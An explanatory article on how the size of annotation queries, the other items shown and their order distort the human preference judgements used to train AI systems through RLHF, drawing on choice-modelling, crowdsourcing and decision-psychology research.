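# How Query Size, Context and Presentation Order Distort the Human Judgements Used to Train AI Systems

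## How are human comparisons collected, and what do the standard models assume about them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it where nobody can write down a formula for a good output, such as a helpful answer or a well-told story. They show people two or more outputs, ask which is better, fit a statistical model to the answers, and train the system to produce outputs that score well on that model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls it the dominant technique for turning a raw language model, which only continues text, into a system aligned with human goals.

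Human comparisons come from annotators, who are usually contractors or crowdworkers. A query is one question put to an annotator, together with the items shown and the form of answer asked for. Its size, K, is the number of items, so a pairwise query has K = 2. Developers mostly ask for comparisons because people use rating scales differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that scores from 1 to 7 are easy to aggregate but that one annotator's 5 is another's 3. A comparison avoids that problem, though it may hide how strong the preference was. An annotator's preference between the same two outputs can still change with the number of outputs on the screen, what the other outputs are, and the order in which they all appear.

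### From a prompt to a training signal

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented early case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned its GPT-3 model on example answers written by contractors. The fine-tuned model then produced several answers to each prompt, such as a request for five ways to regain enthusiasm for a career, and one of about 40 contractors ranked them. OpenAI stored each ranking with its prompt, and these records, covering some 33,000 prompts, are the preference data.

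OpenAI then trained a reward model on the contractors' comparisons. This second network takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, and it was trained so that the answers contractors preferred tend to get higher numbers. In the last stage, the system answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a learning algorithm shifted the system towards answers with higher scores. A penalty kept the system close to the fine-tuned model it started from, so that it would not drift into odd outputs that happened to score well. No person labelled anything in this stage, so the contractors' judgements reached the system only through the reward model's scores, along with any distortion in those judgements that the reward model had learned.

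Some developers leave out the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, treats the two-stage procedure as standard but also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the system in one step on the same kind of human comparisons.

Annotators can only choose among the answers sampled for them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, sampled answers from 21 language models to everyday prompts and classified the values they expressed. In 60 to 80% of cases, a set of four answers from one model contained none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards survival values (the World Values Survey literature's term for economic and physical security). If a user would have preferred one of the missing answers, the data does not record that preference.

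### The forms a query takes

Human comparisons are mostly collected in pairs. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that people often treat RLHF and learning from pairwise preferences as the same thing, and they regard the pair as a very limited way to give feedback. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large recent pairwise dataset from NVIDIA, with 40,476 samples labelled by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Each annotator saw a conversation and two candidate replies, chose one of six grades from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and wrote a sentence or two of justification. Annotators could instead choose a seventh option if neither reply was valid.

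That scale has no option for a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, explain that they omitted it for the dataset's predecessor because they wanted to stop annotators from staying neutral and make them look harder at small differences. Even so, the annotators' answers averaged out to roughly zero in 22% of the samples, which the researchers dropped from training. Other projects do allow ties. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that about 26% of annotations are ties in MultiPref, a dataset with four human annotations per pair. The answer format therefore determines whether a near-equal pair is recorded as a tie or as a weak preference.

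Some projects combine ratings with comparisons. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), which concerns answers to search queries, annotators first score each answer on its own for qualities such as factual grounding and safety, then compare the candidates side by side. They also see reference notes, along with an analysis of the user's intent that the model under training wrote, and this surrounding text is part of the query they answer.

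In a best-of-K query, an annotator sees K items and picks a favourite. Zhang's team at Meta used K = 4 for Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For the opening turn of each conversation, a model wrote three answers meant to differ in their values, and the researchers added one default answer. Picking the best of four reveals the annotator's preference in three of the six possible pairs, those that include the winner. The order of the other three answers remains unknown.

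A full ranking gives a comparison for every pair of items in it. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between 4 and 9 answers at a time. A ranking of K items contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one query yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues said they chose this design for speed. It saves time because much of the work is reading the prompt and working out what it asks for. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) credit earlier language work with the point that a larger set spreads this effort over more answers, but they also warn that rankings put a higher cognitive burden on the annotator.

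The best-and-worst query, which survey researchers call best–worst scaling, falls between the two. By marking the best and worst of four items, an annotator orders five of the six pairs with two clicks, leaving only the middle two items unordered.

In a grouping query, the annotator sorts items by similarity without judging which is better. The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues lists a related type, the similarity query, in which a person compares three items by how alike they are. These answers help a model learn which features people notice. They cannot rank the items, so developers use them to prepare for reward learning and still need to collect preferences afterwards.

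### How much of the labelling people still do

In many projects, an AI judge (a language model) now compares outputs instead of a person. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which studies how to pick the pairs most worth labelling, used a large language model as its annotator so that the experiments would scale and others could reproduce them. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training, collected no new comparisons. It used an existing open reward model, and its RLHF run took only the prompts from HH-RLHF, an older human-labelled dataset. The paper still calls this RLHF, so the term no longer guarantees that a person compared any of the system's own outputs.

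People are still involved, though. Wang and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data despite having the strongest models. They also noted that labels from GPT-4, a common AI judge at the time, limit a dataset to GPT-4's accuracy, and that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers. *Humans in the machine*, published by the news outlet bianet in 2026, describes lawyers, programmers and bankers who write prompts and grade outputs for frontier laboratories through brokers such as Mercor and Surge. Product users also contribute. *Users as Annotators* (2025) studies the labels collected when a chat service asks a user to choose between two replies, without the quality checks that a company can impose on hired staff.

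The hired staff's work has changed. According to the Chinese-language report *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), companies began paying professionals to write detailed grading criteria because they worried that systems trained on people's ratings sounded clever without being reliable. A program can check whether code runs, but somebody has to spell out what makes a financial analysis or an advertisement good.

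Nobody outside the laboratories can say what percentage of the feedback comes from people. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) states that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and that one major provider uses AI feedback guided by written principles, but that there is little transparency about these practices. The public record indicates only that people still compare outputs for new datasets and for commercial laboratories, while much training now uses AI judges or reward models that someone else built.

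### Turning answers into scores

The usual tool for this step is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every output a score s, and makes the probability of preferring A to B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (s(A) − s(B))))

The rationality parameter β sets how closely the annotator's choices follow the scores. At β = 0 the annotator chooses at random, and when β is large the annotator picks the higher-scoring item almost every time.

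Kaufmann and colleagues describe the assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry formula. The annotator senses each item's worth with some random error and picks whichever item seems better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, the choice probabilities match the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The older Thurstone model makes the same assumptions but uses a different curve.

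For rankings there is the Plackett–Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best item, set it aside, pick the best of the rest, and so on. For three items,

P(A, then B, then C) = exp(βs(A)) / [exp(βs(A)) + exp(βs(B)) + exp(βs(C))] × exp(βs(B)) / [exp(βs(B)) + exp(βs(C))]

The first fraction is the probability that A is chosen as the best of the three, and the second is the Bradley–Terry probability that B beats C. For example, A might have a score of 2, B a score of 1 and C a score of 0.

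| | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 | Pure guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B in a pair | 62% | 73% | 88% | 50% |
| A chosen as best of three | 51% | 67% | 87% | 33% |
| Full ranking A, B, C | 32% | 49% | 76% | 17% |

Even at β = 1, an annotator who follows the model exactly gives the correct full order less than half the time.

To fit the reward model, the developer starts from the recorded choices and looks for scores that would have made them likely. For each stored pair, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. With the scores above and β = 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A over B and 1.31 if they chose B over A, so a surprising choice changes the scores more.

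Two quantities stay undetermined. Adding 10 to every score changes no probability, which is why Ouyang and colleagues had to fix a zero point by hand before the last stage of training. And since β only ever multiplies score differences, doubling β has the same effect as doubling every gap. Choices alone cannot tell a careful annotator judging similar items from a careless one judging very different items. Kaufmann and colleagues note that estimating β takes calibration queries whose true scores are already known, which most tasks do not offer. In practice developers usually set β to 1 and let the scores absorb it. (The symbol β in the InstructGPT paper is something else, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.)

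### The assumption about everything else on the screen

Both models assume independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), meaning that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on what else the query shows. In the example, with β = 1 and only A and B on offer, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. When C is added, A wins 66.5% of the time and B wins 24.5%, which is again about 2.7 to 1. In these models, C takes votes from A and B in proportion to their shares, so it cannot make A look better relative to B, although psychologists and market researchers know of many cases where a third option does.

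IIA matters most where developers convert one query form into another. OpenAI split each InstructGPT ranking into pairs and applied the Bradley–Terry loss to each pair, rather than fitting a Plackett–Luce model to the whole ranking. This is valid if people rank as Plackett–Luce describes, because the chance that A ranks above B among nine answers then equals the chance that A beats B in a pair. Otherwise, the method wrongly treats a comparison made among nine answers as if the annotator had seen only two.

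The pairs from one ranking are not independent evidence either. Somebody who ranks A over B and B over C has also ranked A over C, and one tired or hasty reading affects all 36 pairs in a ranking of nine. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Keeping the pairs from each ranking in the same training step prevented this, but it could not show whether annotators would have given the same answers if they had compared the responses two at a time.

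Plackett–Luce also assumes that people rank from the top down. With the same scores and β = 1, someone who eliminates the worst item first and works upwards would produce the order A, C, B about 22% of the time, rather than the 18% the model predicts.

### Errors that average out and errors that stay

Human comparisons are noisy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Some of that disagreement reflects differences in taste, so checking whether one person gives the same answer twice is a better measure of noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but guessing between two responses would have given about 50%.

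Random error of this kind is tolerable. If the true rate of preferring A to B is 73%, 100 answers will typically give an estimate within four or five points of it, and 10,000 within half a point. The variation is also useful because the share of answers favouring B indicates how much better A is. If an annotator always chose A, we would learn only that A is better.

Collecting more answers does not remove every error, even in this example. If one annotator in ten clicks at random, the observed rate settles near 71% instead of 73%, and the fitted gap between A and B shrinks from 1 to about 0.89, though their order stays the same.

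Systematic error pushes answers in a consistent direction. Suppose A always appears first, and appearing first is worth 0.4 points to an annotator who is otherwise as before. A now wins 80% of the time. With 10,000 answers, the developer will measure that 80% very precisely and wrongly conclude that the gap is 1.4. If A instead appears first in a randomly chosen half of the queries, its overall win rate falls to about 72%, close to the true rate. The annotators still favour whichever item appears first, but this no longer consistently benefits A.

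Annotators can share a bias, so agreement between them doesn't rule it out. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that annotators favour assertive answers over factual ones, since facts take effort to check. Data cleaning can make a shared bias harder to notice. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements per pair of answers and removed pairs where even those were far apart. This raised a standard agreement statistic from 0.489 to 0.843, where 1 is perfect agreement. The procedure removes careless judgements, but it would not remove a preference for answers in a certain position if most annotators shared it.

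Cognitive overload is one of four kinds of distortion that come from the query and its presentation. It occurs when a query requires more attention or memory than the annotator has or is willing to use, which makes their judgements worse. Some of the resulting error is random and amounts to a lower β, but shortcuts such as always choosing the longest answer cause systematic error.

Contextual bias is a systematic change in how people judge some items, caused by the other items shown with them, as when a £30 bottle of wine looks reasonable because the list also has one at £120. IIA assumes that this does not happen. A position effect comes from where an item appears in the query. For example, the first name on a ballot picks up votes from people who have no strong view. A sequence effect comes from the queries answered earlier, as when a decent job candidate seems weak to an interviewer who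 has just met an outstanding one. The basic Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce formulas have no term for position or for earlier queries, so when a reward model is fitted with them, such effects can only be absorbed into the outputs' estimated scores or treated as noise.

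## Does showing more items at once make the answers worse?

A larger query saves reading time but demands more of the annotator's attention and memory. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how fast errors increase as items are added. Researchers have measured this mostly on photographs and single words, so most of the evidence applies only indirectly to the long answers that AI systems write.

### What a larger query can yield

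Information theory measures the content of an answer in bits. An answer that picks one of two equally likely possibilities carries one bit, and an answer that picks one of N carries log2(N) bits. An annotator can rank K items in K! ways (K × (K − 1) × ... × 1), so a full ranking carries up to log2(K!) bits. Only an annotator who never makes a mistake would reach the figures below.

| Items shown | Pairs implied by a full ranking | Bits from choosing the best | Bits from marking best and worst | Bits from a full ranking |
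|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 15 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 9.5 |
| 9 | 36 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 18.5 |

A ranking of nine items implies 36 pairs but carries at most 18.5 bits of information, because many of the pairs follow from the others. A longer list adds much less information when people choose only the best item, and going from four items to nine then adds little more than one bit.

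Mistakes reduce all of these figures. Suppose that ranking four answers takes an annotator as long as judging three separate pairs, and that the annotator gets 10% of separate pairs wrong but 20% of the pairs implied by a ranking. A two-way answer with error rate e carries 1 − H(e) bits, where

H(e) = −e log2(e) − (1 − e) log2(1 − e)

That comes to 0.53 bits per pair at a 10% error rate and 0.28 bits at 20%. The three separate pairs give about 1.59 bits in total. The six pairs from the ranking give about 1.67 bits if we treat them as independent, so the extra errors cancel nearly all the benefit of having twice as many pairs. This result is sensitive to the ranking's error rate, since the ranking would give 2.34 bits at 15% and only 1.13 at 25%. Treating the six pairs as independent also overstates how much information the ranking gives.

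These error rates are realistic. If random slips caused all the disagreement between InstructGPT's contractors, each contractor would be wrong on about 16% of pairs. In the Bradley–Terry model, a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20% on the same two answers means that β has fallen by 37%.

A reward model needs scores as well as an order, and Fisher information measures how precisely those scores can be estimated from an annotator's choice. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a best-of-K choice among evenly matched items has a total Fisher information of β² × (K − 1)/K. This is 0.5β² for a pair and 0.75β² for four items, and it never exceeds β². Picking the best of a hundred evenly matched answers therefore provides less information than two pairwise comparisons, even though the annotator has to read all hundred.

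A full ranking gives more information because it consists of K − 1 such choices. Their combined information is 1.92β² for four items, which is worth almost four separate pairs, and 6.17β² for nine items, which is worth about 12 separate pairs rather than the 36 that nine items can form. These figures hold only if β stays the same as the list gets longer. If β falls by 37%, as in the example above, the information falls by 60% and the four-item ranking is worth only about one and a half separate pairs. For closely matched answers, a moderate loss of care can therefore eliminate the advantage of ranking.

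Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019) found a similar theoretical result for the harder goal of recovering the exact order of a whole list from noisy choices. Under the standard choice model, asking for the best of K items instead of the better of two can reduce the number of queries needed by a constant factor, but it doesn't change how that number grows as the list gets longer or the items get closer in quality.

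### Two photographs against three

The best-known argument for showing more than two items at once comes from queries that ask people to group items. In *Crowdsourced Clustering*, Vinayak and Hassibi (2016) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to compare photographs of birds and dogs. Most people cannot name a bird's species, but they can judge whether two birds look alike, and an algorithm can work out the groups from many such judgements.

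In her doctoral thesis, *Graph Clustering*, Korlakai Vinayak (2018) gives the wording of the two queries. With two photographs, the question was "Do these two birds belong to the same species?" With three, it was "Which of these birds belong to the same species?" A query with three photographs covers three pairs and has five possible answers: all three birds match, none match, or only one of the three pairs matches.

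A worker who judged each pair separately could give eight combinations of answers. Three of these are contradictory, such as the one where A matches B and B matches C but A does not match C. The three-photograph query rules out these contradictions, which can make the remaining answers more accurate.

To see how, suppose a worker would misjudge each pair 20% of the time, independently, and that we keep only the consistent combinations of answers. The error rate per pair falls to about 12% if all three birds belong to the same species, and to about 15% on average if only two match or none do. The conditional block model, one of the error models in the 2016 paper, is based on this restriction.

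The improvement does not apply to every pair. When two birds match and the third does not, the same calculation gives an error rate of 26% on the matching pair, while the rate on each of the other two falls to about 9%. A worker who misses the match can still give a consistent answer, that all three birds differ, so the restriction does not rule out that mistake.

Rankings have a similar restriction, since an annotator cannot rank A above B, B above C and C above A. If we again start from independent 20% errors and keep only the consistent orders, the average error rate for three items falls to about 16%. All of the improvement is in comparing the top and bottom items, where the error rate drops to 9%. The rate for neighbouring items stays at 20%, and those are usually the comparisons a developer most needs.

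Vinayak and Hassibi compared the two designs at the same total budget. Where they had a mathematical model of the answers, each query used an amount of the budget equal to the entropy of its answer, which is the average number of bits it carries. For the real photographs, each query used an amount equal to the workers' average response time. Queries with three photographs outperformed queries with two in the simulations and on both Mechanical Turk datasets. The three-photograph queries gave the clustering algorithm more pairs, and a larger share of those pairs were correct.

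The size of the advantage depends on how much longer a triple takes than a pair. The conference reviews of *Crowdsourced Clustering* mention an estimate that a triple costs about 1.5 times as much. At that price a developer gets twice as many pairs for the same money, because each triple yields three pairs. One reviewer objected that the submission gave no reference for the 1.5 figure, and that the researchers had not looked for the price at which pairs would be the better choice. The reviewer also doubted the argument that a triple can never cost more than three pairs, because making three judgements fit together is extra work. If a triple did cost three times as much as a pair, it would yield no more pairs for the money, and only the gain in reliability would remain.

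Another reviewer criticised the assumption that workers make errors at the same rate on every triple. Some photographs are harder to tell apart than others, and a third photograph could change how a worker sees the first two. The experiments on real workers do not depend on this assumption, so the practical result holds for the photographs Vinayak and Hassibi used, but the theory may not predict results for other material.

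### Past three photographs

A third reviewer asked whether showing more than three items would improve the results further. In *Query Design for Crowdsourced Clustering* (Web Conference, 2025), Chen and Korlakai Vinayak took up that question by studying how the number of items in a grouping query affects the accuracy of the answers.

A workshop version of *Query Design for Crowdsourced Clustering* reports diminishing returns beyond four to five items per query. Chen's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Active and Passive Query Design for Crowdsourced Clustering*, reports them beyond four. The two figures are compatible because the curve flattens gradually, so there is no exact threshold.

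Diminishing gains in accuracy mean that each additional item helps less than the previous one did, not that answers get worse after the fourth or fifth item. A flattening curve also doesn't prove by itself that workers were overloaded. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the gains would have to shrink eventually even if workers paid full attention to every photograph. A developer who pays by the minute would still have reason to stop adding items near the point where the curve flattens, because extra items take time to look at and bring little improvement.

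Chen and Vinayak also report contextual bias in the workers' answers. Whether a worker grouped two items depended not only on how similar they were but also on the other items in the query. For example, a worker might group two terriers of different breeds when the query also includes a greyhound, but separate them when it includes a third terrier instead. Chen's thesis describes the evidence for this effect as strong.

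This contradicts noise models that assume a worker's mistakes depend only on the items being compared. It also complicates the case for larger queries. In a six-item query, four other items could influence how a worker compares any given pair, while a pairwise query has no other items. A larger query could therefore give more accurate answers on average but systematically misplace certain items.

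Another way to get more from a fixed budget is to choose each query based on earlier answers. Chen developed an algorithm that does this using only pairs, without requiring workers' error rates in advance. On a real crowdsourcing platform, its advantage over randomly chosen queries was largest for datasets with small groups. When the groups are large, methods that choose their queries in advance may be preferable. If most random pairs are uninformative, choosing better pairs may help more than adding items to each query.

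### Information per second

Getting more bits from a larger query helps little if the query takes much longer to answer. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off by timing people as they judged whether words had positive or negative connotations. In a selection query, the participant picked the most positive word from a list and then labelled it as positive or negative. In a ranking query, the participant put the whole list in order and marked where the positive words ended.

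The researchers recruited 101 people in Britain and the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Each person answered 20 selection queries and 20 ranking queries, each containing two to eight words. Half the people started with selection and half with ranking. The researchers added check questions with obvious answers, such as putting "happy" and "sad" in order, and excluded anyone who got one wrong. This left 83 people for selection but only 63 for ranking. The check questions had just two words, so the difference suggests that people had trouble with ranking even at the smallest size, although there are also more ways to get a ranking query wrong.

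Response times grew roughly linearly with the number of words, K. The fitted times were 4.01 + 0.63K seconds for selection and −0.32 + 4.41K seconds for ranking, which give the following figures.

| Words shown | Seconds to choose and label one | Seconds to rank and label all | Ranking seconds per implied pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 12.9 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 17.3 | 2.9 |
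| 8 | 9.1 | 35.0 | 1.2 |

Ranking three words took about 1.5 times as long as ranking two, which matches the disputed estimate for photographs. With eight words, participants spent only 1.2 seconds per implied pair. This is partly because sorting a list doesn't require comparing every pair of words. Participants may also have taken less care, but response times alone aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

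To find the best query size, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues divided the expected information by the expected response time. For selection queries, this rate was highest with three words. With the same response times but no mistakes, it would be highest with about five, so mistakes make the best list shorter. For ranking queries, the rate kept rising up to ten words, the largest size they considered.

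The result for ten words is an extrapolation, because participants never ranked more than eight. The researchers also tried a curve in which ranking time grows with the square of the number of words. It fitted almost as well as the straight line, explaining 35.6% of the variation in response times compared with 37.3%, but a statistical test favoured the straight line. With the curve, the maximum possible information per second would peak at seven or eight words and then decline. A small change in the assumed response times can therefore change the recommended query size. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues make the same point with another set of assumed times, which makes a choice between two words the best query.

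They then tested how quickly a classifier could learn from each type of query. To reach 75% accuracy in separating positive from negative words, it needed about 1,310 individual labels, 468 selections of one word from four, or 191 rankings of four words. Multiplying these numbers by the response times gives about 95 minutes of human work for the labels, 51 minutes for the selections and 55 minutes for the rankings. Compared with labels, ranking four words therefore saved 85% of the queries but only about 42% of the time, and it took no less time than selecting one word. The largest time saving that Martín-Urcelay and colleagues report, more than 57% compared with labels alone, came from choosing the type and size of query with the best ratio of information to time.

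The choice of items also mattered. When the algorithm picked the four words for each ranking instead of drawing them at random, the number of rankings needed fell from 315 to just under 200. Choosing between two carefully picked words also produced a learned classifier with lower error than ranking two random ones.

These learning experiments used simulated annotators. The researchers drew a score for each word from the spread of scores that people had given it in an existing dataset, then answered the query according to those scores. The scores were just as reliable in a query of ten words as in a query of two, so cognitive overload could lengthen the response times in this study but could not make the answers worse. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues acknowledge that context effects or fatigue may break their assumption that answers are independent. Their estimates are therefore best read as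 what larger queries could achieve if people stayed as accurate as they are with smaller ones.

### Marking only the best and the worst

With four items, best–worst scaling captures up to 3.6 of the 4.6 bits of information in a full ranking, and the annotator doesn't have to order the middle two, which are often the hardest to tell apart.

The direct evidence for best–worst scaling comes from language research. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had people judge the sentiment of words and phrases both by rating each one on a scale and by marking the most positive and most negative in a group of four. With the same total number of annotations, the best–worst scores were more reliable, meaning that two halves of the data produced more similar results. This shows that best–worst scaling can be more reliable than rating scales, but not whether one group of four is better than two or three pairs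 that take the same time.

The method also saves less effort when reading takes up most of the work. An annotator still needs to read all four answers before marking the best and worst, and only avoids having to order the middle two. That step is a considerable part of the task when the answers are short phrases, but it may be a small part when they are essays.

### More items or more complicated items

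Economists have studied a related problem in choice experiments, surveys where people choose between options described by several attributes. A respondent might choose between three bus routes that differ in price, travel time and number of changes. Researchers use the choices to estimate how much each attribute matters, and can also estimate how consistent the choices are. This consistency plays the same role as β.

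DeShazo and Fermo (2002) modelled how the consistency of choices varies with the complexity of the question. They found that adding alternatives made choices more consistent at first, then less consistent. The initial improvement is plausibly because a slightly larger set is more likely to contain an option the respondent clearly likes. With too many options, people start to skip information or settle for something acceptable.

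Caussade and colleagues (2005) varied five features of a choice survey, including the number of alternatives and the number of attributes. Adding attributes increased inconsistency in people's choices more than adding alternatives did. Two long AI answers can differ in many attributes at once, such as accuracy, tone, structure and completeness, so comparing them may be harder than ranking several single words. The number of items, K, is therefore a poor measure on its own of how demanding a query is.

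Psychologists use the term choice overload for a different effect, in which too many options make people less willing to choose or less satisfied afterwards. In the best-known experiment, Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table of either 24 or 6 jams in a grocery shop. The larger display attracted more people, but 3% of those who stopped there bought a jar, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

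Later experiments often failed to find the effect. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between studies. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) argued that the average hid a pattern. In their analysis, overload was more likely when the options were complex, the task was difficult, people were unsure of their preferences, or they intended to choose rather than just browse.

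Annotators who compare AI answers often work under several of these conditions. But a shopper who finds the choice too difficult can leave without buying anything, while an annotator usually has to submit an answer to get paid. Overload in annotation would therefore show up as careless or simplified judgements, which the sales figures from the shopping experiments don't measure. This research gives a reason to expect trouble with complex queries, but it doesn't establish how many answers are safe to show at once.

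### From photographs and words to long answers

A person can take in a photograph or a word at a glance and look back at it with almost no effort. An AI answer might be several hundred words long, so reading each answer only once saves much more effort, but going back to an answer also takes much more.

Suppose a prompt takes 30 seconds to read and each answer is 300 words long, which takes 75 seconds at 240 words per minute. Three annotators who each judge a separate pair would spend nine minutes reading in total. One annotator could read the prompt and four answers in five and a half minutes, and their ranking would imply six pairs. But if the annotator has to reread three of the answers to decide on the order, the ranking takes slightly longer than the three pairs. Sorting four items can require up to five comparisons, so a few rereadings would not be surprising. An annotator who doesn't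 reread has to judge partly from memory, and may rely on something easy to remember, such as length or the quality of the opening.

The calculation can change a lot for a difficult prompt. An annotator might need ten minutes to work out the right answer to a legal or programming question before judging anything. Three separate annotators would then need about 37 minutes in total to judge one pair each, while one person could study the question and read four answers in 15 minutes. With that much time saved, the developer could tolerate much more rereading, or collect several rankings to offset random errors.

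Similarity between the answers also affects the trade-off. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues found that increasing the query size added less information when annotators struggled to tell nearby items apart. Answers sampled from one language model are often similar, so this may apply to them. More varied answers would be easier to compare, but the easiest comparisons provide the least information.

The timing results for words probably understate the effect of difficulty on long answers. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues compared lists their algorithm chose early, midway and late in learning, as a rough measure of difficulty, and found no effect on response time beyond that of the number of words. Deciding whether "safe" is more positive than "worried" takes little investigation at any stage, but checking whether a medical answer contains a false claim can take minutes. An annotator with four answers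 to check may examine each one less carefully than an annotator with two.

The experiments on photographs and words support using small groups in some tasks and show that the number of queries is a poor measure of cost. They do not measure the error rate for ranking four long answers, which a developer would need to know to choose between that and separate pairs. A developer can also save much of the same time on a difficult prompt without showing four answers together, by giving one annotator several pairs from that prompt in a row. In the ten-minute example, this would take about 18 minutes instead of 37, but the later judgements could then depend on the earlier ones.

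## How do the other items shown change a comparison?

Chen and Vinayak's workers grouped the same two items differently depending on which other items the query showed. Researchers have studied such changes since the 1970s, mostly by asking people to choose between products that differ in two attributes. *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2018) lists three major effects from that literature: attraction, compromise and similarity. All three violate IIA, but they change the odds in different directions and for different reasons.

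### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose a user asks how to treat a sprained ankle. Answer A is 300 words long, and 90% of its claims are correct. Answer B is 120 words long, and 70% of its claims are correct. Annotators who see only these two answers split evenly between them. The table gives invented but plausible figures for what happens when annotators also see a third answer.

| Third answer | Choose A | Choose B | Choose the third | Odds of A to B |
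|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | – | 1 to 1 |
| 140 words, 60% correct (attraction) | 42% | 56% | 2% | 0.75 to 1 |
| 30 words, 50% correct (compromise) | 34% | 46% | 20% | 0.74 to 1 |
| 300 words, 90% correct, worded differently from A (similarity) | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.5 to 1 |

In the attraction effect, the third answer is a decoy that is longer and less accurate than B, so B "dominates" it, meaning B is better on both counts. A does not dominate the decoy, because A is much longer. Almost nobody picks the decoy, but adding it moves votes from A to B. Under IIA, the decoy would have taken one percentage point from each.

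B's share also rises above the 50% it had in the pair. This violates a weaker condition called regularity, under which adding an item never raises the share of an item already present. Regularity holds in any model where the annotator assigns each item a value, with some random error, and picks the highest, as long as the values do not depend on which other items are present. The attraction effect therefore rules out many models besides Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce.

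The compromise effect comes from adding an extreme answer. The 30-word reply is the shortest and least accurate of the three, so B is now the middle option, and some annotators who would have chosen A choose B instead. Under IIA, A and B would each have received 40%. In this example B ends up below 50%, so regularity holds, but a stronger compromise effect would violate regularity as well as IIA.

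In the similarity effect, a new item takes votes mainly from the item it resembles. If the new item is similar to A, annotators who want accuracy split between the two, while those who want a short answer still choose B. IIA instead predicts that each of the three items will get a third of the votes.

### Eliminating answers one attribute at a time

Amos Tversky explained the similarity effect in 1972 with a theory he called elimination by aspects. A person picks one desirable feature, with more important features more likely to be picked, and discards every option that lacks it. They repeat this with other features until one option is left. The reference entry *Elimination by aspects* gives the example of a traveller who rules out hotels with fewer than three stars, then narrows the list by distance from the beach.

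The theory reproduces the last row of the table when applied to the ankle answers. Half the annotators start with accuracy, discard B, and choose between the twins more or less at random. The other half start with brevity and discard both twins.

This matters for answers from one language model, since they are often alike. Suppose a best-of-four query contains B and three near-copies of A, and annotators choose B half the time and each copy a sixth of the time. A Plackett–Luce model fitted to those choices would place B about 1.1 points above each copy (ln 3, with β = 1), even though annotators who saw only B and one copy would split evenly. Full rankings are less affected. If annotators rank the copies next to each other, B lands above all of them half the time and below all of them otherwise, so splitting the ranking into pairs gives the correct 50% for B against each copy. Deliberately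 varied answers, like those in Community Alignment, should also reduce the problem.

Elimination by aspects cannot produce the attraction effect, though. A dominated answer has no advantage over the answer that dominates it, so in Tversky's theory nobody chooses it, and adding it doesn't change how often people choose the other answers.

### The beer experiment and the range of values

*Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) first demonstrated the attraction effect. The researchers asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film, each described by two attributes. One beer cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50, while the other cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. The researchers then added a third beer that only one of the two dominated, such as one at $1.80 with a rating of 40.

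On average, the decoy raised the share of the item that dominated it (the "target") by 9.2 percentage points, and the share rose in 18 of 24 cases. The average gain ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets. Only about 2% of choices went to the decoys. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the targets' share fell from 56% to 53%, a smaller difference. Huber and colleagues suspected that many students had repeated their earlier answers.

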